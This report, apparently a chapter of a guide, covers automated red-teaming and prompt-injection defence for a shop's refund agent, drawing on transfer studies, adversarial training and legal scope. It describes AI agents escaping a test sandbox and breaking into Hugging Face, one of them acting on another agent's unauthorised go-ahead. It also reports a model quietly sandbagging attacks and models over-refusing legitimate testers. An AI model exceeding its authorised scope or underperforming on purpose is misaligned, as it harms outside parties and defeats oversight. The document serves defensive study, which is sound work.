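An attack transfers when it is found on one model and also works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied transfer among 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength against a model was the average of the ten scores, and the jailbreak counted as a success if the highest score was at least 0.5.

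To measure how alike two models are, the team used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly in its internal activity, then checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. They chose harmless prompts so that the measure wouldn't depend on how each model had learned to refuse.

The researchers then looked at transfer, meaning how well a jailbreak's strength against one model predicted its success against another. Among all 380 pairs (each of 20 models with each of the other 19), no very similar pair had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

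In this study, strong transfer means that a jailbreak's strength against one model is a good predictor of whether it works on another, even if few jailbreaks succeed. For example, a target might resist 95% of the jailbreaks, and the 5% that work might be the ones that were strongest against a similar model. A tester could use such predictions to decide which attacks to try first.

In a second experiment, the team tested the effect of lineage itself, not just similarity. They trained a Qwen model to imitate a Llama model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and did the same with two other pairs of models from different families. The students became more similar to their teachers, and jailbreaks that worked on a student then worked better on its teacher, even though the student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request. This is good causal evidence that learning from another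 model's outputs increases transfer. However, the largest model in the experiment had 27 billion parameters, and the attacks were jailbreaks of chatbots, not injections against agents.

Attacks can also carry over from one generation of a model family to the next. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test in which a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on a range of OpenAI models. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, but that may only mean the older models were easier to attack.

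All these results concern the model used to test an attack, which may not be the model that writes it. A thief who can't experiment on the support agent could benefit from practising on a close relative of its model. The shop's staff have a test copy of the agent, so they have little use for a stand-in. An attacking model related to the target would help them only if it drafted better attacks on that target than an equally skilled unrelated model, and studies of transfer don't test that.

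### Mistakes that models share

The evidence for shared blind spots comes mainly from studies in which models answered questions or judged claims. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a larger Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models chose the same wrong answer in 42% of their joint mistakes, compared with about 13% by chance.

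Models from the same developer agreed more often, but the size of the effect varied. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added another 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for how likely each model was to choose each answer. The models a tester would most want as attackers may therefore also be the most similar to each other.

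Shared mistakes most directly affect the judge in a red-teaming exercise. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each developer grade the others. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own developer, because judge and model had often chosen the same wrong answer. If a forged delivery note convinces the support agent that a customer is owed a refund, a judge from the same family might also believe the note and record the attack as failed. A program that compares refunds with the list of real orders would not make that mistake.

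A natural remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests how much that helps by examining how pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models in five families, judged the same claims. The main comparison used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model treats a claim as true.

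With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

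### How much a second tester adds

Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula to explain why the benefit was so small. By analogy, it can also describe two testers looking for flaws in the shop's agent:

share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of flaws that each tester misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the share of flaws both testers would miss if their misses were independent. The second term adds the share both miss because they have similar blind spots.

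If each tester misses 20% of the flaws and the correlation is 0.36, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.16, or about 9.8%. The match with the 9.8% that Gorbett and colleagues measured is a coincidence. The table keeps the first tester the same and changes the second.

| Second tester | Misses alone | Correlation with first tester | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
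| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Fully independent | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Same family, more skilled | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Different family, less skilled | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |

In an agent with 100 flaws, switching to an equally skilled tester from another family would uncover one or two more flaws, while switching to a better tester from the same family would uncover three or four more. The unrelated tester loses its advantage once it misses more than about 26% of the flaws on its own. Full independence would help most, but the cross-family pairs that Gorbett and colleagues studied were far from independent.

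These numbers are only illustrative, because the correlations come from models that judged fixed claims rather than wrote attacks. A model judging a claim gives one verdict, while an attacker can revise a draft hundreds of times, so what it misses depends partly on how long it searches. The formula also compares the two testers only with each other, so it can help the shop decide whether a second attacking model is worth adding, but not whether either attacker should be related to the agent.

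### Training against one target or several

The models an attacker trains against may matter as much as its training lineage. OpenAI's early attackers became narrow when they trained against only one defender, especially when only the attacker, not the defender, was learning. Wallace and colleagues report that such attackers did better against the defender they had trained with, did worse against others, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

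Adding defenders widened the search, and Wallace and colleagues think this works best when the defenders are strong against different kinds of attack. In their experiment with nine defenders, some attacks found for one model didn't transfer to the others, so the attacker hadn't just found one attack that worked on every model.

Other work also suggests that trained attackers need to adapt to the target. For example, *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen et al., 2026) found that conversations often recovered from an early refusal by one small Qwen model but rarely from one by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

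A difference in the attacks may explain why the failed transfers seem to conflict with the results from Angell and colleagues. Angell and colleagues mainly used a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, which presumably exploit common weaknesses. OpenAI rewarded its attacker for finding whatever worked on the specific model it was attacking. Similar models may well share common weaknesses but differ in more specific ones. If so, the shop can't rely on attacks that worked on a related model to reveal everything wrong with its own agent.

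GPT-Red is closely related to most of its known targets. It began as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's main tests used it to attack other OpenAI models. Its high success rate is strong evidence that a shared lineage doesn't prevent a model from finding attacks. But OpenAI would need an attacker built from another company's model and trained the same way to find out whether GPT-Red's origins helped it or left gaps in its search.

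### A refund bot and two attacking models

*DeepSeek vs OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) describes a test that the company Humanbound ran in November 2026, in a situation much like the furniture shop's. The test compared an attacker from the target's own developer with one from a different company. The target was a support bot running on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, with one tool for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds. It had information on only two real orders and instructions to resolve requests "in as few steps as possible". The attackers were OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each attacker completed two runs of 97 conversations, with up to eight turns per conversation.

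An attack succeeded if the bot issued a refund for an order that didn't exist. Humanbound checked this in the log of tool calls instead of relying on scores from its model judge, which also came from OpenAI. gpt-6-luna got false refunds in seven conversations in its first run and ten in its second. DeepSeek's model got them in 41 and 50.

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and the theory of shared blind spots would predict one. But the two attackers differed in much more than their relationship to the target. DeepSeek's model played a persistent and believable customer, while gpt-6-luna behaved more like an editor or auditor. Some of gpt-6-luna's messages told the bot not to issue a refund until it had confirmed the details.

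gpt-6-luna also produced many turns that looked like refusals. Humanbound counted turns whose last paragraph began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I won't". It found 57 among the 776 turns of gpt-6-luna's first run, across 48 conversations, and 45 among the 776 turns of its second, across 34 conversations. DeepSeek's model produced one in its first run and none in its second.

Those refusals probably don't account for the whole gap. Even if all of gpt-6-luna's successes came from conversations without a refusal, its success rate in those conversations would be 14% in the first run (seven of 49) and 16% in the second (ten of 63), still far below DeepSeek's 42% and 52%. However, the same reluctance could have weakened messages that contained no obvious refusal. Humanbound suggested that gpt-6-luna's style made it less aggressive and that it sometimes slipped into the bot's voice, but had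 not tested either explanation.

DeepSeek's two runs also differed in hosting service and length. The first had only 580 turns, or about six per conversation, instead of the full 776. These differences make it hard to interpret the increase from 41 to 50, although both runs did much better than either of gpt-6-luna's.

The two models in this test were also fairly distantly related. They had the same developer, but gpt-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is several generations older than gpt-6-luna. The result is therefore poor evidence about whether models that share a lineage with the target make worse attackers, but it is a good reason to try more than one attacking model, especially if the first one finds little.

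### Separating lineage from skill

Humanbound could learn much more by running the same two attackers against a second bot, identical except that it ran on a DeepSeek model. The four pairings would include two in which attacker and target had the same developer and two in which they didn't. The effect of lineage could then be estimated as follows:

lineage effect = average success of the two related pairings − average success of the two unrelated pairings

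Each attacker and each target appears once on each side of the subtraction, so general differences in skill and resistance roughly cancel out. Suppose that on the OpenAI bot, the OpenAI attacker succeeds 10% of the time and the DeepSeek attacker 50%. If they get the same results on the DeepSeek bot, the related and unrelated pairings both average 30% and the lineage effect is zero, which would mean that DeepSeek's model is the better attacker. If the results reverse on the DeepSeek bot, the related pairings average 10% and the unrelated ones 50%, which would be strong evidence of shared blind spots.

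The test would need several models from each developer, because the quirks of any single pair might affect the result. It should also measure technique coverage, since a shared blind spot could easily show up only in techniques that neither the attacker nor the judge noticed.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA came close to this design in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks against one of three practice targets: Qwen3-8B itself, Google's Gemma-3-12b, or Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B. They then tested the trained attackers on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12b, so attackers that practised on the final target can be compared with attackers that practised on a different model.

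But every attacker started as Qwen3-8B, so the experiment varied the practice target and kept the attacker's origins fixed. An attacker that does worse against Gemma than against Qwen might be facing a tougher target or an unfamiliar one. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to train a Gemma attacker in the same way. In some training runs, the target also judged whether attacks on it had succeeded. If the target failed to recognise its own reply as harmful, the attacker could have gone unrewarded for a real success.

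The NVIDIA experiment is more informative about willingness to attack. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately started with a safety-trained model, and further training consistently made it a better attacker, including for harmful goals it hadn't practised. A related model that refuses to attack may therefore improve with training, for those who can afford it.

Human testers can provide a rough control, since they share no training lineage with any model. PIMiner, which used Claude Opus 4.7 to write its attacks, did far worse against Claude Opus 4.5 than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The people in the late-2025 contest also found Opus 4.5 much harder to break than Gemini. The simplest explanation for both results is that Opus 4.5 resists attacks better, whoever writes them, rather than that one Claude model overlooked another's weaknesses.

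A model can successfully attack a target that has the same weights. Gopher drew thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, and in the study by Hofer and colleagues, some of GPT-5's attacks worked on an agent running on GPT-5. These results rule out the strongest version of the worry, that a model can't find its own weaknesses at all. They don't show how many more weaknesses an equally capable model from a different lineage would have found.

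The direct evidence about lineage is therefore thin and gives the shop little reason to choose an attacker by its developer. Skill and willingness are easier to check and probably matter more. The staff could test a few models on weaknesses they already know about, discard any that refuse or barely try, and see which of the rest find the most.

The shop may be able to use more than one attacker. Conversations in Humanbound's test cost between $0.0025 and $0.0036 each, so a run of 97 cost at most about 35 cents. At that price, the shop can run one attacker from its own supplier and one from elsewhere after every change to the agent. If the second keeps finding techniques that the first misses, it is worth keeping, whether or not lineage is the reason.

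## Whether finding attacks makes deployed agents safer

The furniture shop's latest test produced 12 improper refunds, but the support agent is still as vulnerable as it was before the test. The staff could keep the 12 emails and resend them after every change to check whether the attacks still work. They could send the emails to the company that supplies the model, which could retrain the model to resist them. Or they could leave the model alone and change the deployment by cutting the agent's permissions, having a person confirm some refunds, or isolating the agent from text written by strangers.

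Once a model has been trained on an attack, retesting it with that attack is a poor measure of how well it resists attacks in general, because it may resist that one email but not the next. Developers therefore keep some attacks out of training and use them for testing. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.

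### Adversarial training step by step

If the supplier acted on the shop's report, its training program would put one of the emails into a simulated mailbox and have the model work through it many times. In some runs the model would send the stranger a refund, in others it would ignore the planted text and help the real customer, and in others it would do neither. The program would score each run, giving full marks only when the model resisted the attack and finished the customer's task. It would then adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and move on to the next attack, mixing in ordinary tasks so that the model kept its other skills.

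Adversarial training by reinforcement learning needs only attacks and a way to score the model's runs, so it suits developers who can generate attacks automatically in bulk. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer must also supply a good response to each attack and train the model to imitate it.

Work on image classifiers gave the goal its usual mathematical form:

minimise over *θ*: average over tasks *t* of [ maximum over attacks *x* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *t*, *x*) ]

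Here *θ* is the model's weights, and *L* is a penalty that is high when the model obeys the attack or abandons the task. The inner part selects the worst attack in the set *A* for each task, and training adjusts the weights to keep even that penalty low. The shop would like *A* to contain everything a thief might write, but it contains only what the attacking model found. If that is mostly one trick, training can succeed completely on *A* and still leave the agent open to everything else.

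Self-play tries to keep *A* up to date by training the attacker alongside the defender. In a controlled trial, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers: an ordinary model, an ordinary model that could test its drafts, and a model that was learning through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant on held-out tests. This is good evidence that a better attacker can produce a better-defended model, although the trial used a smaller GPT-5 model and only direct injections.

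### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 was the first model to train on attacks from the finished version, and Wallace and colleagues report that it improved on earlier OpenAI models in every test they ran.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and one whole domain kept out of training | Resisted from over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
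| GPT-Red attacking in the replica of the late-2025 contest | Under 4% average attack success rate |
| Recorded human attacks from that contest | None succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

Training excluded agentic coding, so the first row includes a kind of work that GPT-5.6 had not been trained to defend. This row is the most informative and shows the weakest results, with a large minority of attacks still working on some tests. The true weakness is probably somewhat smaller, because Wallace and colleagues deliberately picked strong attacks for part of this testing, and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score.

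In the contest replica, the target was harder to attack than its predecessors, with the attacker's success rate falling steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards. Still, a 4% success rate is high if a thief can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, 17 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real failures tend to cluster in a few scenarios, and OpenAI ran the test without its product safeguards, so the figure does not predict how often attacks on ChatGPT would succeed.

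GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks. One appeared to succeed, but a person checked it and found a grading mistake. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because contestants wrote the attacks in 2025 for other models and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6. Several defences looked nearly perfect against similarly fixed lists of attacks until Nasr and colleagues let an attacker adapt.

The last row shows the largest gain, on a type of attack that GPT-Red was good at writing. GPT-Red supplied five of the six sets of direct injections, and the sixth came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attack each other's prompts. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on the Tensor Trust set, which is evidence that its gains were not limited to attacks written by GPT-Red. But the two models are several versions apart, so some of the improvement may have come from changes unrelated to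 GPT-Red.

A model's resistance to its own developer's attacker is weaker evidence of security than its resistance to an outside attacker. If GPT-Red never tries a technique, GPT-5.6 isn't trained against it, and its test scores don't reflect any vulnerability to it. GPT-Red has had less training with images and long conversations, so a customer who sends doctored photographs might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

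A developer can test a model with an outside attacker that played no part in its training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test by Gray Swan. The company used Shade, an attacker it had trained partly on techniques from its contests. Gray Swan collected 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents, chose places where an outsider could plausibly plant text, and replayed each session on the new model with an injection from Shade. Outside attackers can be biased too. Shade was trained against Claude models, so the report warns against comparing different models' scores. A model from another developer might look safe partly because Shade had never learned its weaknesses.

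### When more attacks gave less protection

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a November 2026 study in which training on the larger of two collections of attacks produced the weaker defence. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attackers against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer, which had learned to vary its wording but not its strategy, succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

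The team retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. They used 40 tasks in which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's collection in 19 tasks (47.5%) and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 (27.5%).

The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to repetition. An attacker that convinces one agent that the user's task is already finished will try the same trick on the next task, and training on thousands of rewordings of that trick teaches the model to resist little else.

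That explanation is plausible, but the study is too small to settle it. If the two retrained models were equally resistant, a gap of at least eight tasks in 40 would turn up about one time in 12. The larger collection also did worse in three of the team's four setups, but a result at least that lopsided against it would happen by chance about a third of the time. By the team's measure, both collections stopped adding much variety early in training, so repetition may not explain why one did better than the other. Even if the gap is due to chance, PISmith's 2,850 additional attacks added no visible protection.

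A related experiment found a smaller effect in the same direction. Damianakis and Psounis cite it from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. After a model was also trained on machine-written attacks that clustered around two templates, an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. He and Wang's team comes from the same three universities as the November study and also tests small models on 40 deliberately vulnerable cases, so the two results shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

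A model might get worse in this way if it learns a shortcut. Damianakis and Psounis point to an example in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user pasted in. Those versions may have learned to distrust tool results specifically and to be less wary of other text. At the furniture shop, such a model might ignore a planted email it found in the mailbox but obey the same email if a staff member pasted it into the chat.

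Jailbreak research gives cleaner evidence that varied training attacks help. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which models resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better when their training attacks covered more skills, with the number of attacks held constant. They haven't yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks, so nobody knows whether its wider coverage of techniques would make an agent more resistant.

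The November researchers tried a remedy called PIPETTE. It sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker more for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, according to Zorz, attackers that revised their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the agent behaviour it rewards, this result can't show how much of the protection came from the variety of attacks.

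### Google's programme for Gemini

Google has reached similar views over a longer period. Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that continually attacks Gemini. The company built the system partly because finding weaknesses by hand was slow. It then fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios containing the attacks that worked, teaching it to ignore the planted instructions and carry out the user's original request. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers concluded this training should supplement other defences, not replace them.

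Google added the other defences to its products in the same year. They include requiring users to confirm risky actions and notifying them about injections (The Hacker News, 2025). In April 2026, Gavish, a member of Google's AI security team, wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

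Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, still treats model training as one layer among several, alongside safeguards that act while the model runs and monitoring after launch. Damianakis and Psounis note that Google now rewards its attacking system for finding new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings, though the company hasn't published its list of techniques or said how many the system covers. The Gemini 3.8 Flash result comes from the same report. More than a year after Google described its programme, an attacker that imitated part of the conversation could still break the model in most scenarios.

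### The cost in useful work

A defence can block injection attacks by stopping the agent from doing its job. To detect this, He and colleagues' study of task alignment measured how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack, and how often it finishes ordinary tasks when there is no attack. A filter that deletes every suspicious email would do well on the first measure, but at the shop it would also delete a customer's complaint that happened to quote a strange-looking delivery notice.

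Google (2025) describes a mild version of this drawback in its own product. When a user asks Gemini to summarise a document and Gemini's safeguards detect suspicious content, the user gets a warning banner instead of the summary. That is probably the right choice if the document contains an attack, but the user also loses the summary when the alarm is false.

Retraining doesn't have to make a model so cautious that it completes fewer ordinary tasks. The Qwen3-4B agent trained with PIPETTE completed 64.95% of clean tasks, against 61.86% for the original. The difference is only three of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which is too small to count as a gain, but there is no sign of a loss.

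Restrictions outside the model can reduce an agent's usefulness much more. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had already worked on a Qwen agent and replayed each once with one of three protective systems (Progent, DRIFT or ROPE) around the agent. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. With the protection on, the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. For a shop that gets 1,000 legitimate emails and perhaps two or three attacks a week, that could mean 180 to 320 more emails for staff to answer by hand. The test also didn't adapt the injections to the new defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 8.3% of the time.

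### What a business can fix without retraining

The furniture shop rents its model and can't retrain it. It can report its 12 emails to the supplier, but the supplier decides whether to act on them, and a later version of the model might have different weaknesses. The shop does control the agent's tools, permissions and approval steps. For an agent with a few well-defined powers, it may be better to start by changing those.

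Limits written into ordinary code work regardless of how an attacker phrases the request. The refund tool could check that the order exists, that the amount doesn't exceed what the customer paid, and that the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. A database lookup would have blocked every false refund in Humanbound's test, whichever model was attacking.

Such limits stop only the harms they exclude. A customer could still lie about a real chair, and an agent that needs a powerful tool has to keep it. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer could still exploit Google's coding agent even after they removed the tools it didn't need for its task.

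Requiring human confirmation stops some of the remaining attacks, but it takes staff time. If the shop's staff had to approve every refund, they would soon be approving them without reading them. They could instead review only unusual refunds, such as one to a new account or a third to the same address, and use the attacking model's successful attacks to decide what counts as unusual.

Isolation is more ambitious. In systems such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the text can't redirect it. This suits an agent that follows its owner's request while reading other people's documents, but it suits the support agent badly because the customer's email determines what that agent should do. The shop could get part of the benefit by having a model with no tools read each email and fill in a form with an order number and a type of complaint. A separate program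 would then decide on the refund from the form alone. A thief could still get false details onto the form but couldn't give the refund program a new instruction.

Filters that scan incoming text are easy to add and, on current evidence, easy to get past. A study by He and colleagues tested several defences for Qwen3-4B, including filters and reminders to ignore instructions in data. On average across the defences, the most successful fixed attack on each worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 chosen for their vulnerability. There is still a convincing explanation for the failures, which is that most of these defences judge whether a text looks like an attack, and an attacker can change how the text looks while asking for the same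 thing.

Flaws in an agent's code are simpler to deal with, because a developer can repair the faulty line, rerun the exploit and see it fail. But these flaws can still be found faster than developers fix them. A flaw can be listed in a catalogue, as those reported by Liu and colleagues were, without being repaired.

After any change, resending the 12 old emails will show only whether the shop has stopped those 12. The staff also need to let the attacking model search for new attacks against the changed agent, and to run a batch of genuine complaints through it. If a new rule blocks every improper refund but also turns away 30 of every 200 honest customers, the shop may decide that occasional theft would cost it less.

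## Who may run an attacking model, and within what limits

The furniture shop's staff retest their support agent after every change, and each retest is a deliberate attack on a computer system. To be lawful, the attack needs authorisation, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it. The permission also needs a scope, which sets out the systems the tester may attack, the methods and data they may use, how long the test may run and who can stop it.

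### Whose permission a test needs

The shop's owner can consent to an attack on the shop's own refund rules. But the support agent runs on a rented model, reads a mailbox on another company's servers, sends refunds through a payment provider and handles customers' addresses. The owner can't consent for those companies or the customers. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, so a tester would need the email host's own permission to break into its servers.

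| What the test touches | Who has to agree | How to keep it out of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rules and order system | The shop | No need |
| The support agent's model | Its developer, through the terms of use | Only by running a downloadable model |
| The attacking model | Its provider, through the terms of use | Only by running a downloadable model |
| Mail server | The email host | Put test emails straight into the test copy |
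| Payments | The payment provider | Use a ledger that moves no money |
| Messages and addresses | The customers | Invent the customers |

The shop's test copy already keeps the last three out, so outside permission is still needed only for the two rented models. Live tests are harder to arrange. In OpenAI's vending-machine exercise, one of GPT-Red's goals was to cancel another customer's order. In a shop open to the public, that customer would not have agreed to take part.

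A written scope restrains a human tester, who could lose a job or face prosecution for ignoring it. An attacking model faces neither penalty, so if it can run code or reach a network, the staff should also enforce the scope in software, for example by blocking its access to every address except the test copy's.

### Terms of use and refusals

Providers' terms can restrict red-teaming even when the customer attacks only its own agent. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy, for example, barred customers from using jailbreaks or prompt injection to get around its safeguards without prior authorisation. The provider's monitoring could also flag a shop for abuse if it sends thousands of injections to a rented model, so the staff should get written permission first.

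Some providers also run verified-access schemes, which relax some of the usual restrictions for vetted users. OpenAI (2026) calls its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber and encourages defenders to apply. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, companies including Cloudflare and Mozilla used Mythos to find hundreds of vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 6,202 apparent flaws of high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90%. Restricted access can therefore be very useful, but a furniture shop with two security staff would have trouble getting it through Glasswing, whose named partners include Apple, Google and JPMorganChase.

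Without special access, an attacking model may refuse to help. A request for an email that tricks a support agent reads the same whether it comes from the agent's owner or a thief, and the model can't check who is asking, so safety training makes it refuse some legitimate testers as well as criminals. The empty outputs from GPT-5-mini and the refusals from gpt-6-luna described earlier are probably examples.

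Refusals can also depend heavily on wording. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which the security expert Katie Moussouris describes a White House report on a supposed jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable declined to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it. Moussouris, who said Anthropic wasn't paying her, considered this the intended behaviour for defensive work. The US government took a stricter view. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government used export controls in June to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing of a jailbreak in Fable's safeguards against hacking. If experts disagree about whether a request is an attack, they can't expect a model to classify it reliably.

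If the attacking model quietly held back instead, as GPT-6 Astra did at OpenAI, the shop could mistake the low attack success rate for good security.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Removing a model's refusals solves that problem but makes containment much more important. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

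Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models the company hosts. Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack by the time it published this account on 16 July, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI, the tester, did not yet know about the attack. Its alert came on 19 July, and its investigators made the connection the next day.

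OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. Naming someone in the scope who can stop a test is of little use if that person doesn't know what an alert means.

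The agents' written reasoning shows why a model's own understanding of its scope is a weak safeguard. One agent noted that its task didn't cover Hugging Face's real systems and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the work, then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Some agents that saw the same discussion refused to take part, so the models' training had some effect, but one willing agent can be enough to cause a breach.

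The test also gave the agents little reason to stop. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. An attacking model needs an acceptable way to report that it has found nothing, especially since the target may be secure.

OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible for the break-in and restricted access to it. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had used knowledge of this incident to improve the monitors, so they may do less well on a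 different one.

In later tests, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A tester who needs a model to write attacks may therefore be able to relax its refusals for that purpose and keep most of the other controls.

OpenAI's case prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have reached the internet. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude had compromised the real systems of outside organisations. Such incidents were rare, but Anthropic didn't find the earliest, from April, until July. Anthropic says the models had their safety training but lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring. Safety training alone is therefore not enough to keep an attacking model within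 its scope.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in those incidents to a mistake in setting up an outside firm's test environment. It also describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anyone who hires an expert tester still needs to check how the tester contains its models.

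All these tests measured hacking ability, which is different from looking for weaknesses in an agent with its owner's consent. The shop's attacking model writes one email at a time and has no network access, so it has far fewer ways to cause outside harm. The risk of outside harm is greater for tools like AgentXploit, which run code and try exploits.

### When guarded models refused the defenders

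Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours rather than the days it would usually have taken, and none of the stolen credentials in the records left Hugging Face's systems.

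Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious material or have its account flagged. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its written account is more restrained than Delangue's comments. It says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

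*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the tools that had refused. That is a good argument against a blanket ban, although the incident doesn't show that GLM 5.2 was the only downloadable model that could do the work.

OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access scheme. Earlier admission might have prevented the refusals, if the unnamed models included OpenAI's. Verified access helps most when a defender arranges it in advance. For the shop, that means applying before its first test, or at least checking that a downloadable model can do the job.

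### Cathedral and Anthropic

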